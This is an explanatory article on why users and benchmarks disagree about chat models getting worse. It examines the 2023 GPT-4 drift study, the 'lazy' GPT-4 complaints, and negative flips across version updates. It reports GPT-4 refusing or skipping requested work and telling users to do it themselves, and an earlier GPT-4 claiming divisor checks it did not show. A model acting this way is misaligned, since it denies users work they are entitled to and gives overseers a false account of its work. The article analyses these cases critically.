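# Are Reported Capability Regressions in Chat Models Real?

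## What it means to say that a chat model got worse

Since 2023, users of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude have repeatedly complained that a model has become worse, describing it as lazier, more forgetful, quicker to refuse, or careless with code. Some complaints follow an announced update, while others arise when no change is visible outside the company. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks scored in a standard way, often show no decline over the same weeks and sometimes show a gain.

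A benchmark can correctly show no decline while users correctly report one, because the two rarely deal with the same system. Many benchmarks reach the model through its API (application programming interface), which lets software call the model directly. Users mostly reach it through an app or a coding agent that adds instructions, settings and history. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude users were angry about its performance. Later that month, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in its own products, chiefly the coding agent Claude Code, and reported that the API was unaffected. On that account, anyone who tested the API that spring would correctly have found no decline.

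### The path of one message

Suppose a programmer types "the login test fails, please fix it" into a coding agent. The message goes first to the harness, the program around the model, which bundles it with earlier messages and a list of tools the model may use, such as reading a file or running a command. The weights, the numbers that training produced and that make up the model itself, hold no memory between requests, so the model can't use any part of the conversation that the harness leaves out. A provider can therefore make a model seem forgetful without changing its weights, by resending less of the history or by changing how the harness does compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so that work can continue in limited space. The provider can also remove tools. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant removed canvas, a workspace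 for editing text and code, but kept the model's name. The research group Epoch AI reports results on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for each pairing of model and harness because the choice of harness affects the score.

The bundle also includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider or a developer places before the user's messages. A few sentences in it can change the tone of every reply. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational.

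Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. More thinking generally gives better answers but takes longer, so providers keep adjusting the default. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster replies, and accidentally lowered the Extended setting too. It lowered Standard again on 3 February and restored Extended on 4 February. For 25 days, users who had chosen Extended got less thinking than before, though the model's name and menu entry hadn't changed. Anthropic also lowered the default in Claude Code to medium effort in March, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Fortune.

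Routing determines which model's weights process a request. With GPT-5, OpenAI turned ChatGPT into a system that switches between models automatically, and since March 2026 it has moved paying users to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Safety checks can also redirect a message. Anthropic runs classifiers, small AI systems that look for dangerous requests, in front of Claude Fable 5, and when one flags a biology question, the request goes to Opus 5, which knows less about the subject. Anthropic intends users to see that switch. However, Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of sabotage.

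The request now reaches the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the weights and return the answer. Anthropic states in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights stay fixed for a given model ID, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them may change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. According to Anthropic, if a previously stable model starts to act differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

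Finally, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the whole bundle. The serving stack draws one token, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Providers can replace the weights without changing the product name. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant after training it to recognise users in distress, and kept the name. Other entries in the release notes are vaguer about what changed. OpenAI said the February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant would bring a more measured tone and clearer advice, which either new weights or new instructions could have produced.

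The model's answer returns along the same path, where a classifier may block it. If the answer contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. Otherwise, the harness displays the answer.

### Snapshots, aliases and "the same model"

Developers who call a model through an API can usually choose between a snapshot and an alias. A snapshot is a dated release that doesn't change, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, from 13 June 2023. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot without the user changing anything. In late 2023 the alias gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to the June snapshot, and OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum post *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies*, gave 11 December as the date it would switch to the November one. If the switch went to plan, a program that called gpt-3.5-turbo on 10 December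 and again on 12 December used two different models without any change to its code. OpenAI still uses aliases. In July 2026, according to its *Changelog*, gpt-5.6 pointed to a model called gpt-5.6-sol.

A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in its model IDs with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the newer dateless names move to the latest version.

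OpenAI also retires snapshots, giving at least six months' notice for generally available models. Its *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, one of the versions at the centre of the 2023 dispute over GPT-4. Once a snapshot of a closed model is gone, outsiders can no longer run it to check their memory of how good it was.

Names in a chat app are even looser. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, it moved existing conversations onto GPT-5.3 Instant or a version of GPT-5.4, so discussions begun with one model continued with another. "The same model" might therefore mean the same menu entry, the same alias, the same snapshot, or the same snapshot with the same harness, settings and serving stack. A user who says that the model got worse probably means the menu entry, while a provider who replies that the model has not changed may mean the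 weights, so both statements can be true.

### Three senses of "worse"

A capability regression is a loss of the ability to do a task, even with suitable prompting and settings. For example, a model that used to translate a letter into correct Welsh might now make grammatical mistakes no matter how the user words the request or how much reasoning the settings allow. Such a loss is hard to prove because, however many prompts fail, an untried one might still produce a correct translation, which would refute the claim.

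A behaviour change is a different response to the same request, whether or not the underlying ability has changed. For example, a new version might return the same code as the old one but add a friendly explanation around it. A person may like the explanation, but a program that runs the reply directly will crash. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay on the 2023 dispute, uses this distinction to argue that behaviour should drift much more than capability, because companies seldom repeat the expensive first phase of training, which produces most abilities, but regularly do the cheaper fine-tuning that shapes behaviour.

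The same essay concedes that the difference may be little comfort to a user who has spent weeks finding prompts that work. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, similarly said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that people learn how to get what they want from a model and have to write their prompts differently when it changes.

A product regression is a decline in users' results caused by any part of the delivered system, including the harness and its defaults. Anthropic confirmed a fault of this kind in Claude Code. After a session had been idle for an hour, the harness began to discard the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it had made its earlier edits, even though the model's weights were as capable as before.

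These senses overlap. If new weights cannot do an old task, the user also has a product regression, and a behaviour change that breaks someone's workflow is a product regression for that person. It still matters which claim a piece of evidence supports. A steady score from the API is decent evidence against a capability regression on the tasks it covers, but very weak evidence about the product.

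### What a test holds still

The simplest kind of test is a single-turn test, which gives the model one request containing all the necessary information and grades the response. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes its parts as a prompt, a response and grading logic. The test runs in a new session with no earlier messages, and a program usually does the grading, so the result doesn't depend on a human grader's mood or memory. This makes it easy to repeat the test and to compare two versions of a model.

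In real conversations, a user may forget to mention something and add it four messages later, or change the goal halfway through. The model's earlier replies, including any errors, stay in the history and become part of the input for its next reply. If the conversation gets long enough, the history may be compacted. And because the user reacts to each answer, if two versions of a model give different first replies, the rest of the conversation will differ too. A multi-turn test, in which information, corrections or new demands arrive over several messages, is meant to capture some of this. It often needs a second language model to play the user, as Anthropic notes, and that model adds variation of its own.

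*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows how much conversation history can affect a model's accuracy, using sessions of up to 100 turns. When GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had the earlier dialogue in its context, its accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty. Its replies grew more alike and stayed fairly coherent, so measures of stability and coherence gave little sign of the drop. The model is weak and the sessions were unusually long, so the figures may not apply to current models. But the model's weights did not change during a session, so a user late in one would see a steep decline that a single-turn test on the same day would not detect.

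Coding benchmarks are easy to misread here. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used one, the agent receives a written report of a software bug and has to fix it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents made 1.88 million tool calls over 60,000 attempts at such tasks, or about 31 per attempt. In the sense that matters for users' complaints, each attempt was a single request in a fresh session, because it began from an empty history and no person spoke after the opening message. Some writers, including Anthropic, nevertheless call such attempts multi-turn because of the repeated tool calls. The harnesses also did no compaction.

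### Why identical runs differ

A chat system draws each token from a set of probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, and at temperature 0 the system should always choose the most likely token. In practice, the output can still vary because of tiny rounding differences, which depend on how the hardware splits up the work and which other requests it is handling. One different token early on can lead a coding agent to take a completely different approach.

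Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their set-ups ten times on the same 500 tasks, changing nothing between runs. The best and worst runs of a set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, Qwen3-32B, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks at temperature 0. They used open-weight models, and the spread for a leading commercial model may be larger or smaller. Some spread is unavoidable, though, so detecting a real change requires enough runs to distinguish it from this variation.

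Individual users see the same randomness but have far fewer attempts to average over. If an agent succeeds at a certain kind of task three times in four, about one in sixteen people who try twice will see it fail both times. If that happens in the week of an update, they can easily blame the update.

### Six rival explanations

When users report a decline, there are six possible explanations, and more than one may hold at once. The first three are changes to the delivered system. The weights may have changed, through new training or because an alias moved to another snapshot. The serving may have changed, so that the same weights run on different hardware or software, or a router sends some requests to a different model. The harness may have changed, including the system prompt, the tools, the handling of history or the default reasoning effort. The fourth explanation requires no change to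 the system. Some users get a run of bad responses by chance, and people tend to post about bad runs more than good ones.

Changed use is the fifth possibility. People who succeed with small tasks bring larger ones, hold longer conversations, or tell their colleagues, who ask for other things. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, found that what people ask does shift. They compared real English prompts that users had sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024, using a measure of overlap called MAUVE, on which values near 0 mean that two collections of text have little in common. The average was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and only 0.05 between prompts from different places. They also found that performance declined, but they tested small models that they had fine-tuned on the earlier prompts,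 which differ greatly from a general chat model with millions of users.

A model may also seem worse because the people judging it have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for rising expectations in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. They kept only votes on fixed snapshots and on models with fixed open weights, which left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share also rose when Chen and colleagues followed the same voters over time. In 2024 the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Harder questions could produce a similar pattern. Adjusting for the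 language, content, length and difficulty of the prompts reduced the monthly rise only to 1.57 points, but the records did not include the text of the prompts, so harder questions may still explain part of the rise. It is also impossible to tell from the votes whether people came to demand more or learned where to look for mistakes.

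## GPT-4 in 2023: the study that seemed to prove a decline

When people complained about GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI's first answer was also that the users had changed. On 13 July, Peter Welinder of OpenAI wrote that the company had not made GPT-4 dumber and that each new version was smarter than the one before. The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"* reported his hypothesis that people who use a model more heavily start to notice problems they had missed. A popular rumour was that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save computing time and money. Neither explanation came with measurements, but a study that appeared five days after Welinder's post seemed to provide them.

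### What the study compared

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both snapshots of each model through its API, so the comparison did not rely on people's memories of how good the earlier versions had been. The researchers sent each question as a user message with the default system prompt, at a low temperature of 0.1.

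The first version of the study had four tasks: recognising prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. A revised version added four more, including a medical licensing exam and opinion-poll questions. Programs did most of the grading by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Chen and his co-authors read every reply to the sensitive questions and decided whether the model had really answered.

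Two results from the first version attracted most of the attention. In one test, GPT-4 was asked whether a number such as 17077 is prime and told to think step by step before answering yes or no. It got 97.6% of these questions right in March and 2.4% in June. In the coding task, the share of its answers that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. Some enthusiasts took these results as proof of what they had been saying, and news reports declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider. But Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

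Even a perfect comparison of the two snapshots could not have explained all the complaints. Many were about ChatGPT rather than the API, and OpenAI regularly adjusted how ChatGPT used the model. The dates don't fit well either. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to the study that July in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They wrote that many enthusiasts had been convinced of a decline for a couple of months. But according to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the June snapshot came out on 13 June, and the alias gpt-4 was due to move to it on 27 June. Unless ChatGPT received the new weights early, the first complaints must have been about something else.

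### Five hundred primes

Narayanan and Kapoor found that all 500 numbers in the first version of the prime-number test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. A program that always printed "yes" would score 100%, and one that always printed "no" would score zero. If an update changed a model's usual guess from yes to no, its score would collapse even if it had never been able to tell prime numbers from composite ones.

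On a balanced set of 50 prime and 50 composite numbers, a program that always answers "prime" scores 50% because it gets only the primes right. A program that always answers "composite" also scores 50%, so an update that turned the first program into the second would not change the score.

To test whether GPT-4 was guessing in this way, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 moved in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally awful at the task and that the update had changed only which way they guessed.

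Narayanan and Kapoor also read the March version's working. Asked whether 19997 is prime, it correctly listed the primes up to 139 that would need to be tried as divisors, then stated that none of them divides 19997, without showing any divisions. They thought it was only pretending to check, although they admitted that the line between checking and pretending is unclear. Kapoor later speculated that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on fewer primes after March, which would have changed its default answer. OpenAI did not discuss how it trained the model, so outsiders could not test that idea.

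### The corrected test

By the end of October, Chen, Zaharia and Zou had added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. On the mixed set, GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. That is a much smaller fall than the first one, but still a large one. The revised *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* also gives the results for primes and composites separately. Scaled down to the balanced set of 100 numbers and rounded, they look like this:

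| | Primes right (of 50) | Composites right (of 50) | Total (of 100) | Score on primes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "prime" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Always says "composite" | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 49 | 35 | 84 | 97.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1 | 50 | 51 | 2.4% |

The June version is almost indistinguishable from the program that always says "composite", as Narayanan and Kapoor said. The March version fits their description less well, because it correctly labelled about seven in ten composites.

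The likely reason is that the two teams used different composites. About two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, and Chen and colleagues report that the March version identified these correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately used only composites with no factor below 30, about one in twenty of those in the range, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. If the March version caught nearly all the easy composites, it must have missed most of the others, and both results can be right. The March version would then have handled the easy composites but given unfounded answers on the hard ones, while the June version mostly did not attempt the task.

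### An instruction that stopped working

GPT-4's average reply to a prime-number question fell from 638 characters in March to 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". The prompt told the model to think step by step. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, tends to help because the model can use each written step when it produces the next one. The June version did not follow the instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same thing when they repeated the test, but thought it didn't matter much because the March version hadn't really carried out the steps either.

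A second arithmetic task in the revised study makes that harder to maintain. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. For each question, GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, and the correct count was always between 0 and 4. Its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The most common count was correct for only about a third of the questions, so a fixed guess can't explain the March score. It can nearly explain the June score, since the June version usually answered 1.

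Chen and colleagues also asked the same questions without telling the model to think step by step:

| GPT-4's accuracy | March, answer only | March, step by step | June, answer only | June, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers | 27.0% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The June version did slightly better than the March one on happy numbers when neither was told to write out its working. Nearly all of the decline came from the June version no longer writing out its working when asked. This is good evidence of a change in behaviour that greatly reduced accuracy, but two prompt wordings are far too few to show whether the model's ability had declined.

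### Correct code that counted as failed

For the coding task, Chen and colleagues took 50 recent problems from the easy category of LeetCode, a website of short programming exercises. They told the model to write only code, and sent its reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. The June version usually put a line of three backquote marks before and after its program. Chat apps use these marks to display code in a box. Python can't run them, so the judge rejected the whole reply even if the program inside was correct.

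Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had checked only whether the code ran, not whether it was correct. That was not quite accurate, because the judge accepted a program only if it also passed the site's tests. But a correct program surrounded by extra text got zero, the same as an incorrect program. In the revised study, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the code again. The March version stayed at 52%, and the June version rose from 10% to 70%, so the apparent fall of 42 percentage points became a gain of 18. Of the 50 problems, the June version solved 35 and the March version 26, so some of the gain may be luck, but there is no sign of a loss.

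The same flaw produced the study's largest improvement. On questions that required several searches of Wikipedia, GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The harness for this task, built with the software library LangChain, required replies in a particular format, which the March version often failed to use. In one case, that version correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats, but the harness returned an error because it couldn't read the reply. The 1.2% score is therefore a poor measure of how well the March version could answer such questions.

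Chen and colleagues suspected that many of the declines came from a weaker tendency to follow instructions, so they tested instruction-following separately, with mixed results. When they asked GPT-4 to give a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, its success rate fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June, but the June version failed because it capitalised the first letter of the answer, not because it left out the brackets. Told not to apologise or call itself an AI model, GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June, which is a more substantial failure. On three simple formatting instructions, such as capitalising letters, its success rate changed by at most four percentage points in either direction, although the June version did worse when it had to follow two of them at once.

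### Results that moved in both directions

Several other scores improved. GPT-4 solved about 27% of the visual puzzles, up from about 25%. GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2% on the mixed set of primes and composites, partly because in March it had tended to write "No" before reasoning its way to the correct answer. It also improved from 30.6% to 48.2% on happy numbers.

GPT-4's score on the medical exam dropped from 86.6% to about 82%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version must have corrected some old mistakes while making new ones. Later studies of version updates measured this pattern directly.

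Some changes were better or worse depending on what the user wanted. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of the sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When Chen and colleagues wrapped the same questions in a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, the share fell from 78% to 31%. OpenAI presumably wanted GPT-4 to answer fewer of these questions. But the share of opinion poll questions on which GPT-4 picked an option also fell, from 97.6% to about 22%, which would ruin a project that used the model to simulate survey answers.

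For the opinion questions, Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the change could be due to randomness. When they ran the same GPT-3.5 snapshot twice, between 2.8% and 7.0% of its answers differed, compared with 27% between the March and June snapshots. The two versions clearly behaved differently, which Narayanan and Kapoor never disputed. They objected to inferring a loss of ability from that difference, and to the rumour that OpenAI had weakened the model on purpose. Zaharia confirmed to them that he and his co-authors weren't suggesting this.

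The argument moved quickly because Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' replies, and both snapshots were still available. Critics could read the transcripts and run the missing half of the test.

### Harm without lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that a behaviour change can hurt users as much as a lost ability, and the coding result suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose a company had built a tool that passed GPT-4's code straight to a Python interpreter. If its tasks resembled the LeetCode problems, the tool would have worked about half the time with the March version and one time in ten after the alias moved at the end of June, even though the programs inside the replies were, if anything, better. A few lines of code to strip the extra marks would fix the tool, but someone would first have to find the cause.

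OpenAI partly accepted the point. On 20 July, two days after the study appeared, it wrote that most of its metrics had improved with the new versions but that performance on some tasks might get worse. It said this was why developers could choose a fixed snapshot. It also kept the March versions available until at least June 2024, instead of retiring them in September 2023 as planned. OpenAI attributed the extension to feedback from customers and its community, and did not mention the study.

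That helped developers who used the API, but ChatGPT users could not pin a version. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, and thought people were more likely noticing its flaws now that the novelty had worn off. But *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* (Willison, 2023) says that the lack of release notes might be the most important issue. Without them, a user whose prompt stopped working had no good way to tell whether OpenAI had changed something.

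### "Lazy" GPT-4 at the end of 2023

The next wave of complaints came in November. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that entrepreneurs, tech executives and other professionals said OpenAI's best models had begun to refuse some requests or to explain how people could do the work themselves. Programmers received code with comments such as "add logic here" in place of parts they had asked for. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania said that his informal tests suggested the reports might be true. According to CIO Dive, he found that the system could still carry out the tasks but prompted users to do the work, which describes a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

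On 8 December, OpenAI used its official ChatGPT account to acknowledge feedback that GPT-4 was getting lazier (ChatGPTapp, 2023). The company said that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness was not intentional and that it was looking into a fix. Many readers took this to mean that an unchanged model had become lazy by itself. OpenAI rejected that idea in a follow-up post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, explaining that differences in a model's behaviour can be subtle, that only some prompts may get worse results, and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice.

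The update of 11 November was therefore the obvious possible cause. Complaints grew loud within about two weeks of it, and OpenAI's statement that nothing had changed since then does not rule it out. OpenAI added that training runs using the same data can still produce models with noticeably different personalities and refusal behaviour, so a new version could be unintentionally lazier. But the company published no comparison of GPT-4 before and after the update, and The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* noted that users had been complaining about GPT-4 in ChatGPT for months.

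The best public measurement of this laziness came from the developer of aider, an open-source coding tool. His article *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* explains that his usual benchmark of 133 small exercises hardly showed the problem, because the new GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three of them. He therefore built a test of 89 tasks that required moving a piece of code within a large file without omitting any of it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20%, and the June version of GPT-4 scored 26%. When he had the models write their edits in a different format, the scores rose to 61% and 59%, respectively.

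That comparison gives some support to the complaints, because the June version scored higher in the original format even though 28% of the tasks were too long for it to read. The gap is small, though, and the longest files may have been hard for GPT-4 Turbo as well. Changing the edit format affected the scores much more than changing the model did, which shows that GPT-4 Turbo could do much of the work it had been skipping. Users had also been sharing tricks such as telling the model that they had no hands or would tip it $2,000, but the scores got worse when he added several of these to the prompt together.

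### The winter break test

The most popular explanation on social media was that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. ChatGPT's system prompt included the current date, so this was at least possible. Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested the idea through the API. He repeatedly gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. In the figures Willison quotes from him, the 477 May replies had an average length of 4,298 and the 477 December replies averaged 4,086, about 5% shorter. According to a t-test, a standard statistical test, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a million.

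According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Harvard researcher Ian Arawjo objected that the lengths did not follow the bell curve that the t-test assumes. That is a fairly minor problem with samples this large. He also ran the test again and could not reproduce the result, which matters more. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* adds his point that users would not have noticed such a small difference. Other users also had trouble reproducing the result, and Zaharia thought it could well be due to chance.

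Even a reliable difference between Lynch's two prompts would have been weak evidence for a winter break. Almost any edit to a prompt can slightly change the length of the replies, so he would have needed to test the other ten months and several tasks. A shorter program may also be as complete as a longer one. The complaints had begun in November, before the system prompt could have included a December date.

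Early in 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*). But a programmer wrote in the forum post *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version* that the January model was lazier on aider's benchmark than the one it replaced.

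## Version updates that raise the average and still break some answers

An update can correct some mistakes while introducing new ones, as happened with GPT-4's medical exam answers in 2023. A score counts only the right answers, so even a rising score can't show how many answers the update broke.

Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 830, so the score rises by three percentage points. A comparison question by question might look like this:

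| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The 60 questions that only the old version got right are negative flips, and they make up 7.5% of its right answers. If they were spread randomly across users' work, people would gain three right answers for every two they lost, and few would complain. But if most of the 60 concern Scottish property law, a lawyer in that field will see only a decline, and the higher average score is no evidence against the lawyer's report of one.

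Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two easily confused ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the losses by all items, which gives 6% in this example. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) applies the same measure to language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides the losses by the items the old version got right, which gives 7.5%. The gap is larger when the old version was less accurate. If it had got only 200 questions right, the same 60 losses would still be 6% of all items but 30% of its right answers.

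### From GPT-3.5 to coding agents

In an early comparison, *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) had five versions of GPT-3.5, released between March 2022 and September 2023, label online comments and GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic. They treated each pair of an older and a newer version as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9% of labels went from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised accuracy, 87.9% still got at least one label wrong that the older version had right, though a single such error among up to 1,000 texts was enough to count.

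Toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the GitHub discussions but 90% of the losses there, so the new versions mostly erred by failing to flag toxic discussions. The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt also included two labelled examples, so two developers using the same alias for the same task could have truthfully reported opposite results.

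Newer models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of small open-weight models on six benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3 was 2.1 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, but it missed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3 gained 3.1 points and missed only 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved.

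Part of that difference probably comes from guessing. The models had to answer the MMLU-Pro questions without writing out any reasoning, and Qwen2.5 got fewer than half of them right. Some of its right answers must have been lucky guesses, and a new version that guesses differently will get those questions wrong without any loss of knowledge.

Coding agents can also score higher after a model update and still fail tasks they used to solve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) lists SWE-bench results for pairs of successive models. The share of solved tasks rose from 58% with OpenAI's o3 to 66% with GPT-5, while the outcome changed on 17.6% of tasks. GPT-5 must therefore have succeeded where o3 failed on 12.8% of tasks, and failed where o3 succeeded on 4.8%. Some of the change may be due to the harness, which was a newer version for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than one point above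 Opus 4.5 in the same version of the harness, but 12% of outcomes differed, so it must have lost more than 5% of the tasks and gained slightly more. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues likewise found more negative flips in updates with smaller average gains, partly because each negative flip lowers the average gain.

### Flips that an unchanged model also produces

Some of these losses would have appeared without any update. A model that solves a task half the time will go from right to wrong in one out of four pairs of runs, on average. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which an unchanged agent built on GPT-5.1 answered the same 200 questions four times with the help of a scientific simulator. On 118 of the questions (59%), it was right in some runs and wrong in others. Anyone who mistook two of those runs for tests before and after an update would have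 found many "broken" answers.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) had several Claude models write code through the web interface. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They took this as a hint that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

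The remedy is to give each item to both versions many times and compare success rates. In the most thorough study of this kind, *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) sent 900 items to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, with the same settings. They counted an item as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. To check the method, they pooled the runs of two versions, split them at random into two groups and reran the analysis, repeating this 1,000 times. The method flagged no items in at least 95% of these shuffles, so the changes it found in the real data are very unlikely to be noise.

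| Update | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard (olympiad maths) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
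| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update, including those that raised the average score, made the model reliably worse on some items. These losses are probably more common in this study than in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which these models succeed only some of the time. Some losses also reflected formatting rather than ability. Sol's decline on IFBench shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 under a more lenient grader that ignores surface formatting. GPT-4's code had failed for a similar reason in 2023.

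Xu and Wu also checked what a tester would have seen with one run per version. Across all their comparisons, including a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, single runs showed 175 flips from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were on items that had become reliably worse. Most of the others were on items that had hardly changed or whose change was still unclear after 50 runs, and eight were on items that had reliably improved. The single runs also missed 115 of the 202 items that had become reliably worse.

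*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found much the same with small open-weight models and ten runs per item. In Meta's update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 425 items had reliably changed. Single runs flagged 329 items as changed, of which 83 were noise, and missed 179 of the reliable changes. In both studies, single runs gave a tolerable estimate of how many items had changed but were poor at identifying which ones.

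Cacioli's test of the same Qwen update makes Sheng and Lu's figures more believable than their method alone would. Sheng and Lu ran each model only once, at temperature 0, so they did not control for resampling. Cacioli found that, of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 306 had become reliably better and 254 reliably worse. Those losses are 12.7% of the questions, close to the 12.2% from Sheng and Lu's single runs. Half of the questions that changed shifted by at least nine answers in ten, which is far too much for chance. Cacioli also found similar numbers of losses after randomly swapping the labels of the two versions. But swapping the labels on a whole set of runs turns a gain into a loss of the same size, so this check can show whether gains outnumber losses but not whether the changes are real.

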